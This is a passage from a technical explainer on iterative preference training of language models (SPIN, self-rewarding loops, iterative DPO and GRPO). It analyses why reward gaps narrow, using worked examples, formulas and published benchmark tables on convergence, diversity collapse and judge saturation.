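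A better version of the objection concerns noise. The penalty for leaving the target holds only on average over unlimited data, but a real round has a limited number of pairs. Of 1,000 pairs from the converged example, about 320 contain two different answers, and these will rarely split evenly between the two orders. A typical split would be 169 to 151. If it favored the first answer and training fitted the sample exactly, that answer's probability would move from 0.80 to 0.81 with λ = 2, and to 0.92 with λ = 0.1. If the split favored the second answer instead, the first answer's probability would fall to 0.57 with λ = 0.1.

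As the policy approaches the target, the systematic part of the update shrinks towards zero, but the random part remains because two draws from the same distribution still differ. A small λ magnifies the effect of this randomness. A large model can also memorise which answers came from the dataset, which lowers the training loss without teaching it anything general. A converged policy can therefore deteriorate if training continues, even though the theorems are correct. Chen and colleagues note that a larger λ makes training more stable near the target, which is a reason to raise it late in the run, as they did.

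### Later runs of SPIN

Several teams have since run plain SPIN as a baseline for their own methods. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeats the identical-sample argument and tests it on Mistral-7B. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes ineffective training to the shrinking difference between chosen and rejected answers, and uses a smaller Qwen model. The table gives plain SPIN's score after each round. The benchmarks differ, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

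| Source and model | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | – |
| Wang, Sun and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.28 | 57.13 | 57.26 | 57.47 | 57.61 | – |
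| Xie, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 68.5 | 71.9 | 71.1 | 70.6 | – |

Two of the runs level off smoothly, as the convergence view predicts. The other three peak and then fall by 0.5 to 1.3 points, but none collapses.

The Mistral model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied more than the averages did. It was 38.3, 32.9, 40.3, 34.9 and 34.7 in successive rounds. The test has 1,319 problems, so sampling error is about 1.3 points, and movements of five to seven points reflect real changes in the policy. A policy converging on its target should not produce such swings. Overshooting would produce them, and so would noise magnified by a small λ. A run with λ above ½ throughout would help to test both explanations.

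In the second row, the decline after round 3 was also uneven. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 57.7 to 53.6, while the score on IFEval, the test of instruction following, rose from 14.5 to 22.9. Random drift would be unlikely to produce such a large gain, so the policy was still learning something from its pairs, though this made it worse at something else.

### What the proposed remedies show

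Wang, Sun and colleagues propose T-SPIN, which changes SPIN in two ways. It adds rejected answers from the initial policy, called anchored negatives, and trains the model to prefer its recent answers to them. This comparison stays informative after the gap between the model's recent answers and the dataset's answers has closed. T-SPIN also drops the reference model, so its loss depends on plain log-probability gaps. Its average score rose in every round, from 39.75 after the first to 43.47 after the fifth.

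The ablation weakens the paper's explanation, because a vanishing advantage did not by itself make the average fall. Without the anchored negative, the averages were 39.75, 39.45, 41.63, 41.64 and 41.79. This version has the same supposed defect as SPIN, since its loss is also constant for identical answers, yet its average did not decline in the late rounds. The anchored negative did help, adding about 1.7 points by the end.

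Dropping the reference also has a theoretical drawback, because a policy that matches the target no longer stays there. In the two-answer example, once the policy matches the 80/20 target, chosen and rejected answers come from the same distribution, and a loss built on plain log-probability gaps is lowest when both answers are equally probable. With T-SPIN's default settings and an initial policy at 50/50, the exact minimum of the next round would put the first answer at 0.54. T-SPIN's scores improved anyway, presumably because real training never gets near the exact minimum. This is a reason to be wary of arguments about these methods that rely on exact minima.

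SPACE keeps the reference but classifies each answer separately as coming from the dataset or from the model, which raises the probability of dataset answers and lowers that of generated ones. When the two answers are identical, these effects balance if the answer's probability stays where it was. The pair therefore holds the policy in place, whereas under SPIN's loss it has no effect. Wang, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy that minimizes the SPACE loss matches the data, and that a policy that already matches the data stays there. Theorem 5.2 already guarantees that SPIN stays at the data once it matches, and SPIN's exact update at λ = 1 also matches the data at its minimum.

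In practice, SPACE did much better than SPIN. The Mistral model's average rose to 50.18 in the first round and 52.43 by the fifth, against 48.57 for SPIN. The gap had not had time to vanish in the first two rounds, so avoiding a vanished gap cannot explain most of SPACE's lead in those rounds. The team observed another problem in SPIN's first round. The implicit reward of the dataset's answers fell during training, and the margin widened only because the reward of the generated answers fell faster. SPIN was making its target answers less likely while the two sets of answers were still easy to tell apart.

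Xie gives a different reason for SPIN's decline on formulas. Two different formulas, such as SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5, can compute the same result. SPIN rewards the first when it is the reference and penalises it when the second is the reference. Xie calls these updates contradictory. They are a normal part of how the policy learns the right proportions in distribution matching, but they add noise and don't help the model compute correct results.

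FormulaSPIN runs each generated formula and compares its result with the reference's. Formulas with a wrong result keep full weight as rejected answers, while those that reach the right result in another form get a weight of at most 0.25. The method drops exact copies and formulas that fail to run. In Xie's comparison, the share of test formulas that matched the reference exactly rose from 68.5% to 72.5%, 74.1% and 74.9% over successive rounds (the main results give 70.1% for the first round). Removing the equivalent formulas left the share of correct results almost unchanged, at 86.9% instead of 87.1%, but cut exact matches to 70.1%, so training on the equivalent pairs had mostly taught the model style.

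FormulaSPIN then levelled off too. On a second dataset, later rounds scored 69.1%, 68.9% and 69.2%. Like SPIN, it used smaller steps in the fourth round, which explains some of the slowdown. But the model could already produce many of the correct formulas that it failed to give as its first answer, and further rounds of training were not turning them into first answers. On 128 test problems, sampling ten formulas and taking the most common result raised accuracy from 86.7% to 93.8%.

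### Convergence without a fixed target

Self-rewarding training has no dataset of answers to match, so SPIN's theorems do not apply. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* gives a guarantee for this case, but it uses the policy's own log-probability as the reward, which is far simpler than the written grading that Yuan and colleagues used. The analysis assumes that, in every round, the model's most probable answer to each prompt has a probability of at least $c$ and a log-probability at least $\gamma$ higher than that of the second most probable answer.

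Let $n$ be the number of pairs per round and $T$ the number of rounds. Let $\kappa_0$ be the average, over prompts, of one divided by the initial probability of the favourite answer, so that an undecided model has a large $\kappa_0$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}+\frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{\left(1+\sqrt{nc}\right)^{(T-1)/2}}\right].$$

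The second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so a model that starts with no strong preference among answers soon strongly favours one. The theorem guarantees internal consistency, but the bound does not measure whether the favoured answer is correct. The paper describes the early rounds as aligning the model with its own high-confidence outputs rather than with any external preference.

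A small example shows the difference from SPIN. Suppose the policy gives one of two answers 60% of the time, and each round maximises the log-probability reward with a penalty of strength 2 for moving away from the previous policy. Each round, if solved exactly, raises the odds of the more likely answer to the power 1.5. Over five rounds, that answer's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.65, 0.71, 0.80, 0.89 and 0.96. These probabilities are the same whether it is the better answer or the worse one.

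The assumption about $\gamma$ also limits what we can conclude from the theorem about a narrowing reward gap. The assumption requires the favourite to keep a minimum lead in every round. In the example, that lead grows, while pairs of samples that differ become rare.

### The generation–verification gap

A judge can improve on the policy's answers only if it recognises quality that the policy does not reliably produce. Researchers call this room for improvement the generation–verification gap, defined as how much better a model's answers become, on average, when the model selects among them using its own judgement. A gap can exist because checking an answer is often easier than writing one. For example, a model may multiply two large numbers incorrectly and still detect that the last digit is wrong.

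The formula for the expected reward gap provides an estimate. If scores are roughly normal, the chosen answer lies as far above the average sample as the rejected one lies below it. The chosen answer's advantage over a typical sample is therefore half the reward gap:

gain from selection = ½ × $c_N$ × reward spread × judge agreement

In the earlier example with seven samples, a spread of 1 and an agreement of 0.6, the outside judge's gap was 1.62, so choosing the best sample improved the answer by half that, 0.81. If the outside gap falls to 0.2, the improvement is only 0.1. This supports part of the convergence view, because a small outside gap means the loop has little left to gain from its present judge.

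Convergence doesn't show that the policy is good. A judge might check only whether a program runs. Once training has continued until every program runs, the judge scores them all equally. The policy has then converged under this judge, even if half the programs compute the wrong result. An outside judge that tested the results would find a large reward spread, and there would be almost no agreement between the two judges. A better judge could restart progress, much as UltraFeedback did after SPIN.

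### Saturation with an answer key

Gains can also fade when the judge makes no mistakes about the final answer. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B Chat on about 7,500 problems from GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions per problem. The researchers marked each solution right or wrong using an answer key, paired right solutions with wrong ones, and trained with DPO plus a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen solution. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds.

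The gains fell from 17.5 points to 0.5, but the reward gap never narrowed because every pair consisted of one answer scored 1 and one scored 0. Saturation instead lowers the usable-pair rate, the share of prompts whose samples include both a good and a bad answer. Problems that the model always solved produced no pairs. Pang and colleagues anticipated this shortage and raised the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last two rounds, hoping to get enough wrong solutions. In a loop with a pass-or-fail judge, a constant reward gap is therefore not evidence that the model still has much to learn.

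They suggest that reusing the same problems limits how much the model can learn in further rounds. Their voting results fit that explanation. Taking the most common answer among 32 samples gave 88.2% after the third round and 88.7% after the fourth, about seven points above the single-answer score both times. As with FormulaSPIN, the samples contained better answers than the one the model gave by default. The model had learned much of what it could from its training problems but still had room to improve on new ones.

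### Matching a target and favouring one answer

These examples show two kinds of convergence. In SPIN's theory, the policy comes to match the dataset, and still writes different answers in the same proportions. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, the policy concentrates on one answer per prompt.

When the judge is external, where the loop settles depends on the reference. In the idealised objective behind DPO, the best policy is the reference multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled, where $r$ is the judge's score. Suppose two answers start at 50% each, a fixed judge scores them one point apart, and β is 1. With a fixed reference, the probability of the better-scored answer moves to 0.73 and stays there. If the reference is instead replaced with the current policy after each round, every round multiplies the odds by $e$, and the probability goes to 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98. This loop settles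 only when the better-scored answer has nearly all the probability. That outcome is closely related to the entropy-collapse results for iterative training.

The two kinds of convergence produce different samples. With four samples per prompt, a policy that gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time produces both answers for 59% of prompts, so a judge can still form pairs with a clear gap. If the split is 98% to 2%, both answers appear for only 8% of prompts. In SPIN, the gap between the dataset's answers and the policy's own can close completely while the policy's samples still vary in reward. When the pairs instead consist of the best and worst samples from the same policy, a gap remains even after the policy matches a varied target.

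A gap that falls towards zero in a self-rewarding loop therefore needs an explanation other than convergence. The one benign exception is a policy that has reached the top of the scale, for example by solving a mathematics problem correctly every time in different words. An outside judge would then give nearly all the samples close to full marks, and their wording would still vary. If the outside scores have levelled off well short of full marks, either the answers have become alike or the loop's own judge no longer detects the differences between them.

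## The view that diversity and signal are collapsing

A policy trained on its own samples can lose the variety that the training depends on. Each round makes the chosen answers more probable, so the next round's samples contain more of them and fewer alternatives, until the best and worst samples barely differ. The policy also stops finding better answers, because it rarely writes anything unusual. On this view, a narrowing gap is a warning sign, and further rounds make the problem worse.

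### The ninefold narrowing

The best-known measurement comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues, who ran ordinary self-rewarding training on Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds. The average gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini as an outside judge, shrank ninefold. The two answers in a pair also grew more alike, measured by the cosine similarity of their last-layer features (the network's vector representations of the text). The researchers attribute the shrinking gap to a loss of diversity and describe a vicious cycle in which similar answers make poor training pairs. They also prove a theorem under which the DPO gradient vanishes as the two representations converge.

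If the number of samples per prompt stays fixed, a ninefold fall in the outside gap means that reward spread times judge agreement fell to about a ninth. The spread alone could have fallen ninefold, or both could have fallen threefold. The rising similarity between answers suggests that the spread fell. A judge that had started picking pairs at random from a varied pool would also have narrowed the gap, but with little effect on how alike the answers were. The similarity is weaker evidence if the vectors came from the policy itself, since training changes those too. GPT-4o-mini also used a five-point scale, on which good answers bunch near the top.

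The same run's benchmark scores don't look like a collapse. The table includes Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares the model's answers to difficult requests with GPT-4's.

| Round | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.96% | 8.73% | 6.3 | 4.81 |
| 1 | 10.99% | 13.29% | 6.7 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 15.71% | 17.00% | 7.7 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 17.08% | 17.54% | 9.4 | 5.74 |
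| 4 | 19.69% | 19.92% | 8.8 | 5.66 |

The Arena-Hard scores for the last two rounds have 95% confidence intervals of about ±1.3, so the drop from 9.4 to 8.8 is within the noise. The AlpacaEval win rate rose in every round, by 5.0 points in the first and 2.6 in the fourth. If the gains had shrunk in proportion to the reward gap, the fourth round would have added about half a point.

On other tasks the run did stall. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53.2% after the first round to 54.6%, 54.9% and 55.0% in later rounds, and the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, stayed at 23.8% from the second round on. The run was therefore slowing down, although its conversational answers were still improving. None of these benchmarks would reveal a loss of variety, because they score one answer per prompt.

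### How a loop concentrates on one answer

Chen, He and colleagues show mathematically how such a loop can lose its variety even when the judge makes no mistakes. Their model covers one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. A table of numbers $P_{ij}$ gives the probability that the judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$, and each round trains the policy to the exact optimum. Three settings control the loop:

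- α is the degree of reference refresh. At 0 the reference never changes, and at 1 the latest policy replaces it every round.
- λ is the on-policy share, the fraction of sampled answers that come from the current policy and not from a fixed source.
- β is the strength of the update. It runs opposite to DPO's β: a larger value here lets the policy move further from the reference.

The main analysis uses identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that works directly with the probability of winning a comparison. Its optimum has a simple formula. If $\pi_t$ is the policy at round $t$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original reference and $\mu_t$ the mixture that supplies the samples, then

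$$\pi_{t+1}(i)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\,\exp\!\Big(\beta\sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_t(j)\Big).$$

The sum is answer $i$'s average win rate against the sampled answers.

Suppose a model starts by giving two answers a 50% probability each, and the judge prefers the better one 70% of the time. β is 5, with full refresh. Against a copy of the better answer, the better answer wins 50% of comparisons and the worse one wins 30%. Against a copy of the worse answer, they win 70% and 50%. The better answer's win rate is 0.2 higher in both cases, so each round adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 to its log-odds.

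| Round | Probability of the better answer | Chance that two draws differ | Chance that four draws include both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.035 | 0.07 |

The probabilities match those in the earlier example of a fixed judge with a refreshed reference, because the log-odds also rose by 1 per round there. Although the judge here reports the true preferences without error, and those preferences stay at 70 to 30 throughout, the policy gives the less popular answer only 2% of the time after four rounds. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports the same tendency in reinforcement learning from human feedback and in DPO, and traces it to the penalty that ties the policy to its reference, under which the majority's preference ends up with far more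 than its share.

When a policy can give only two answers, concentrating on one of them lowers the share of sampled pairs that are usable but doesn't change the reward gap within each usable pair. The same happens with a pass-or-fail judge. Real answers vary by degrees, so the reward gap shrinks when a policy concentrates on a few similar ones.

As in the earlier example, the probability of the better answer stays at 0.73 with a fixed reference and approaches 1 with full refresh. With partial refresh, its log-odds settle at 1/(1 − α), which gives a probability of 0.88 for α = 0.5 and 0.993 for α = 0.8. The on-policy share makes no difference here because the better answer leads by 0.2 whatever the samples are.

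Theorem 14 extends the result to longer lists of answers. It assumes that the answers have a consistent ranking and that preferences grow stronger, or at least no weaker, the further apart two answers are in it. Under full refresh, the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability, eventually falls in every round and tends to zero. Starting from a more varied model only delays this. Under partial refresh no answer disappears completely, but the top answer's probability eventually stays above

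$$1-\frac{1}{e^{\beta\lambda\delta/(2(1-\alpha))}-1},$$

where δ is a positive constant that depends on how far each answer leads the next one in the ranking. With δ held fixed, stronger updates and a more fully refreshed reference push this bound towards 1.

### Stable loops and oscillating loops

Theorem 13 gives a condition under which the loop settles on a single policy from any starting point, whatever the preferences:

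$$\alpha+\frac{\beta\lambda}{2}\,\big\lVert P-\tfrac12\big\rVert<1.$$

The double bars stand for the largest singular value of the table after subtracting one half from every entry, which measures how strong the preferences are. In the two-answer example it is 0.2, so with fully on-policy sampling the theorem guarantees stability for α below 0.5. The example settles for every α below 1, so the condition is stricter than necessary, and full refresh can never satisfy it.

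A stable loop can still have very little variety. If all samples come from a fixed source, λ is 0 and the condition holds for every α below 1, however large β is. A large β can then put nearly all the probability on one answer, and the loop will stay there.

Some preferences have no consistent ranking. A judge that attends to accuracy in one comparison and brevity in another might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Chen, He and colleagues study the symmetric case, in which each of these preferences has probability ½ + a. Giving each answer a third of the probability is then an equilibrium, but it is unstable if

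$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3}>1.$$

With a = 0.2, β = 5 and fully on-policy sampling, this happens once α exceeds about 0.82. The policy first favors A, then C because C beats A, then B because B beats C. With full refresh, any amount of on-policy sampling makes the equilibrium unstable. In a loop like this, the reward gap might rise and fall instead of narrowing steadily. An appendix proves versions of the oscillation and stability results for DPO.

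To see which behaviour is more common, the team built preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of model answers on several attributes. They took four answers to each prompt, picked an attribute at random for each pair and turned the difference in ratings into a preference probability. Filtering left 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 that met the ranking assumption, and the team simulated 3,000 rounds on each. Raising α or the product βλ made the swings larger on the cyclic tables and drove entropy close to zero on the ranked ones.

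The ranked tables outnumber the cyclic ones by about 42 to 1, even though choosing attributes at random makes cycles more likely. Concentration therefore looks like the more common danger, although the filtering removed tables that fitted neither group. The simulations updated four probabilities directly, without training a language model, and ran for hundreds of times more rounds than most real loops.

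The model predicts the direction of change better than its speed. Yuan and colleagues' DPO setting of 0.1 corresponds to β = 10 in this notation. If a DPO round reached its exact optimum at that setting, a 70-to-30 preference would raise the better answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.9998 in one step, which is far more than real training does.

### When the judge scores good answers equally

In these examples, the policy concentrates because the judge ranks the answers. Variety can also disappear with an automatic checker that returns only right or wrong, even though it doesn't rank one correct solution above another.

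Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, explain how diversity collapses in reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to a problem and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Its objective depends only on the total probability of a correct answer, so a policy that always writes the same correct solution scores as well as one that alternates among ten.

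Random sampling breaks the tie. A solution that appears more often in the samples receives more updates, which makes it appear more often still. For two correct solutions $y_1$ and $y_2$, Lochab and colleagues derive the expected change per update as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right]=\eta\,A\,N\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big),$$

where η is the learning rate, $A$ the reward signal that all correct answers share and $N$ the number of samples. The more probable solution pulls ahead, and its lead grows faster as it widens. A solution with a probability of 1% has only a 15% chance of appearing among 16 samples. When it doesn't appear, it loses probability to those that do.

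In a toy problem with several equally probable correct outputs, GRPO collapsed onto whichever one happened to be most common in the early samples. In full-sized models, the typical symptom is a rise in pass@1 and a fall in pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The policy becomes more reliable on a single try but solves fewer problems over many tries.

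Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, reach a different result for GRPO. In their model, the average update leaves the proportions among correct solutions unchanged, and only random drift reduces variety. Lochab and colleagues assume ordinary gradient steps on a table of scores, which change a probable answer's score more than that of an improbable answer with the same reward. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar instead assume steps that change the log-probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same amount. Neither assumption fits a neural network exactly, since training on one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

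Their result for DPO is more of a problem for the collapse view. They find that when the judge scores all correct answers equally, DPO pushes the probabilities of those answers towards each other, because the less probable ones receive a stronger push. In the exact DPO solution, however, equally scored answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. In both accounts, DPO's objective doesn't favor one correct answer over another. If a DPO loop with a pass-or-fail checker still loses variety among correct answers, the cause must be sampling noise or the way the network generalises.

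A judge with finer scores rarely produces exact ties, so the ranking mechanism applies to most of its pairs. Some of those rankings may reflect little more than familiarity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that human annotators prefer answers to which an untuned model assigns higher probability, even among equally correct ones. A reward model that copied their preferences perfectly would therefore still favor conventional answers. Several newer methods try to protect variety. They include versions of DPO, described in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026), that can record a tie instead of forcing a winner.

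### Diversity loss over repeated rounds

In an early experiment, *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) measured variety directly over repeated rounds of training. They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics, programming and commonsense questions, using an answer key to check which answers were correct. They compared iterative DPO with iterative supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, and with a method that alternated the two. With iterative DPO, Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 61.8% to a peak of 71.0%.

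They then drew 50 answers per problem from each round's Mistral model and measured variety by counting distinct word sequences, comparing the answers' meanings with a separate text-embedding model and, for mathematics, counting distinct equations. All three measures fell over the rounds under every training method, among both correct and incorrect answers. By the embedding measure, DPO preserved slightly more variety than fine-tuning on correct answers. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's analysis predicts that ordering, since fine-tuning on correct samples gives a winner-takes-all result in their model. Their analysis does not predict the fall in variety among correct answers under DPO.

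Wu and colleagues also tested whether later models could solve problems that the first one could not. They took the problems that a later model answered correctly and the first model got wrong when each gave its single most likely answer. Given up to 64 tries at each of these problems, the first model solved nearly all of them at least once. They interpret this to mean that training had mostly taught the model to select correct answers it could already produce.

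That is strong evidence for problems that are hard to guess, such as those in mathematics and programming. It is much weaker evidence for the commonsense questions, which have five options, because random guessing has an 89% chance of finding the right one at least once in ten tries. The experiment also tested only how many of these problems the first model could solve. Testing whether later models had lost solutions would require giving them repeated tries as well.

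In another test, models trained on GSM8K were tested on algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Iterative DPO improved overall accuracy but widened the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest levels, so the gains came mostly from easier problems.

### How much of the loss comes from preference training

Earlier training stages may have caused most of the loss of diversity seen after preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers published a checkpoint after each training stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

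| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think models, which reason at length before answering, lost most of their diversity while imitating example answers from just two other models, so they had little left to lose during DPO. The Instruct models learned from a wider range of sources and lost more diversity during DPO. On a few mathematics and programming tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity.

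The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept nearly all their diversity, so checkable rewards don't always cause a severe collapse. Their accuracy on GSM8K was also much lower, at 50% to 61% compared with 93% for Think. In the Instruct line, the reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K.

The table shows that a loop may start from a model that has already lost much of its variety, so a narrow gap in the first round could come from the fine-tuning data. The table can't show what several rounds would do, because each Olmo line had only one DPO stage. If the gap narrows over later rounds, the cause has to be in the loop.

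Counting distinct words would have missed most of this loss, because the Think model's stories used more varied wording than the base model's but were much more alike in meaning. Removing exact duplicates from preference pairs therefore won't stop the chosen and rejected answers from being paraphrases of each other.

### Variety among good answers

Some of the loss of diversity in all these measurements is just improvement. A policy that stops writing bad answers must lose variety, because bad answers differ from good ones and from each other. It is more useful to ask whether the policy still writes different *good* answers.

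In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with 108 open-ended programming tasks. They sampled 32 programs per task from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if their outputs differed on at least one input. They also tested creative writing, with a language model judging quality and similarity.

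By this measure, preference-tuned models were more diverse than base models by a large margin in both programming (1.29 standard deviations) and writing (1.53). Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, DPO gave a clear gain in writing (0.96), but its gain in programming (0.39) was not statistically significant. Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models generally produced more duplicates than supervised fine-tuned ones, but their overall diversity was higher because many more of their programs were valid.

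A made-up example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a model writes 32 programs, of which 8 are valid, and those 8 are all different. After training, 30 of its 32 programs are valid, and 15 of those are different. A user now has nearly twice as many different valid programs to choose from, even though half of the valid ones are repeats.

The scoring rule makes the result less conclusive because it counts a valid program and a broken one as different. Even if all of a model's valid programs do the same thing, the score rises from about 0.32 to 0.50 when their share rises from 20% to 50%. A program can also count as valid because it runs without errors, even if it does nothing useful.

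Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on tasks with checkable answers by comparing the loss of diversity among all answers with the loss among correct ones. On IFEval, the test of instruction following, 83% of the loss remained when they looked only at correct answers. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics and 38% for MBPP, a set of short programming problems. On HumanEval it was under 10%, so removing errors explained almost all of the measured loss there. However, the Think model's correct programs were still similar in structure by measures designed for code. How far the reply holds therefore depends heavily on the task.

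The variety that remains among correct answers has practical value. On a set of algebra problems, two of the Olmo models were each right about 49% of the time with a single answer. Voting among 16 samples raised accuracy by 15 points for the model with more varied correct answers and by 7 points for the other, which had half as much variety.

A closed reward gap is harmless when every answer already earns full marks. But ten copies of the same mistake also leave no gap, and the preference loop then has no better answer to learn from. The Olmo models showed signs of this problem on TruthfulQA, where every model was less accurate with voting than with its single most likely answer. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the models had converged on the misconceptions that the questions test for. Preference pairs drawn from such samples would seldom include a correct answer.

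## The view that the judge can no longer tell responses apart

The reward gap depends on the judge as well as the answers. Suppose a policy writes four summaries of a contract, and one of them gets the notice period wrong. A lawyer would rank that summary last. A judge that mainly scores relevance and clarity might give all four full marks, or slightly different scores at random. On this view, the policy's answers still differ enough to learn from, but the labels no longer reflect the differences, so a better judge would help much more than more varied answers.

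### Scores that pile up at the top

The judge prompt in self-rewarding training awards up to five points, one for each criterion. An answer earns the first point for being relevant, the second for addressing a substantial part of the question, and the third for usefully answering its basic elements. The fourth point requires a well-organised answer written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth requires an expert answer tailored to the user. No criterion directly measures correctness. A capable chat model earns the first three points on most ordinary questions, which leaves only the last two to separate its samples.

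Suppose the judge gives one answer a 5 in 90% of gradings and a slightly better answer a 5 in 95%, and gives each a 4 otherwise. If it averages three gradings per answer, the two answers tie 66% of the time and yield no pair. When they don't tie, the worse answer gets the higher average 31% of the time.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports that a judge's scores drifted towards the top of this scale. To improve the judge along with the policy, the team used Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three roles. It wrote seven answers to each prompt, graded each answer 11 times, and then, as a "meta-judge", compared its own gradings and picked the more accurate ones. The team trained the model with DPO on pairs of answers in all four rounds and on pairs of gradings in the first two.

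To measure how the judge changed, the team used successive versions to grade answers from the original model. The average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds of judge training. Because the original model wrote all the answers, the policy's progress can't explain the rise. The meta-judge probably caused it, because it preferred the grading with the higher score in 63% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the second, so training rewarded generous grading. The team reports that this drift sped up saturation and made the judge worse at telling answers apart. The judge also began to award fractional scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt calls for whole points, and this partly offset the problem.

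### How often a close pair gets the right label

Random errors in the scores matter more as the answers get closer. Suppose each score equals the answer's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two scores then has an error with a standard deviation of √2. If the true gap between two answers is $d$, the judge ranks them correctly with probability

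$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A true gap of 2 gives a label accuracy of 92%, a gap of 1 gives 76%, and a gap of 0.2 gives 56%. The judge in this calculation never gets worse. Its labels become unreliable only because the answers have moved closer together.

Averaging several gradings of each answer improves label accuracy, but slowly. With 11 independent gradings per answer, accuracy at a gap of 0.2 would rise to 68%, and getting back to 92% would take 100 gradings. Averaging does not remove errors that recur in every grading, such as a factual mistake about the subject.

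Real self-judges can be close to chance even before any drift. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* sampled two answers per prompt from the original model and kept the 170 pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders. The original model agreed with GPT-4 on 56% of them. Over four rounds of training, agreement ranged from 53% to 57% for the version trained with ordinary self-rewarding and from 55% to 59% for the version with judge training. The sampling error is nearly 4 points, so neither kind of training made a clear difference.

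A second test in the same work is evidence against the view. Each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers from the original model, as it would when forming a training pair. With ordinary self-rewarding, agreement with GPT-4 on these pairs rose from 55% after the first round to 64% after the fourth, counting ties as half. Without ties, it rose from 60% to 78%. The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 also improved in every round, from 26.9% to 35.5%, so the policy could learn from labels of this quality. But the test did not cover answers from later policies, which are better on average and may be closer together, which would make them harder to rank.

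### A steady gap between equally good answers

Noise can also hide the loss of real differences. If a judge scores seven equally good answers with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the highest and lowest scores will differ by 2.70 on average. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers then looks large, even though the labels are random.

The next table extends the calculation to answers that differ in quality. The judge again picks the best and worst of seven answers, with the same amount of noise. The true spread is the standard deviation of real quality among the samples.

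| True spread | Average gap in the judge's scores | Average true gap | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.82 | 1.91 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.60 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 2.76 | 0.11 | 65% |
| 0 | 2.70 | 0 | 50% |

When the true spread falls from 1 to 0.2, the true gap between chosen and rejected responses shrinks 18-fold, but the gap in the judge's scores falls by only 28%. A steady gap in the training judge's scores therefore doesn't prove that the true gap is steady.

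Saturation, by contrast, narrows the reported gap, even when real differences between responses remain. If nearly every grade is a 5, errors have little room to spread the scores out. If a judge has both problems, the reported gap could follow almost any trend.

### Judges that share the policy's mistakes

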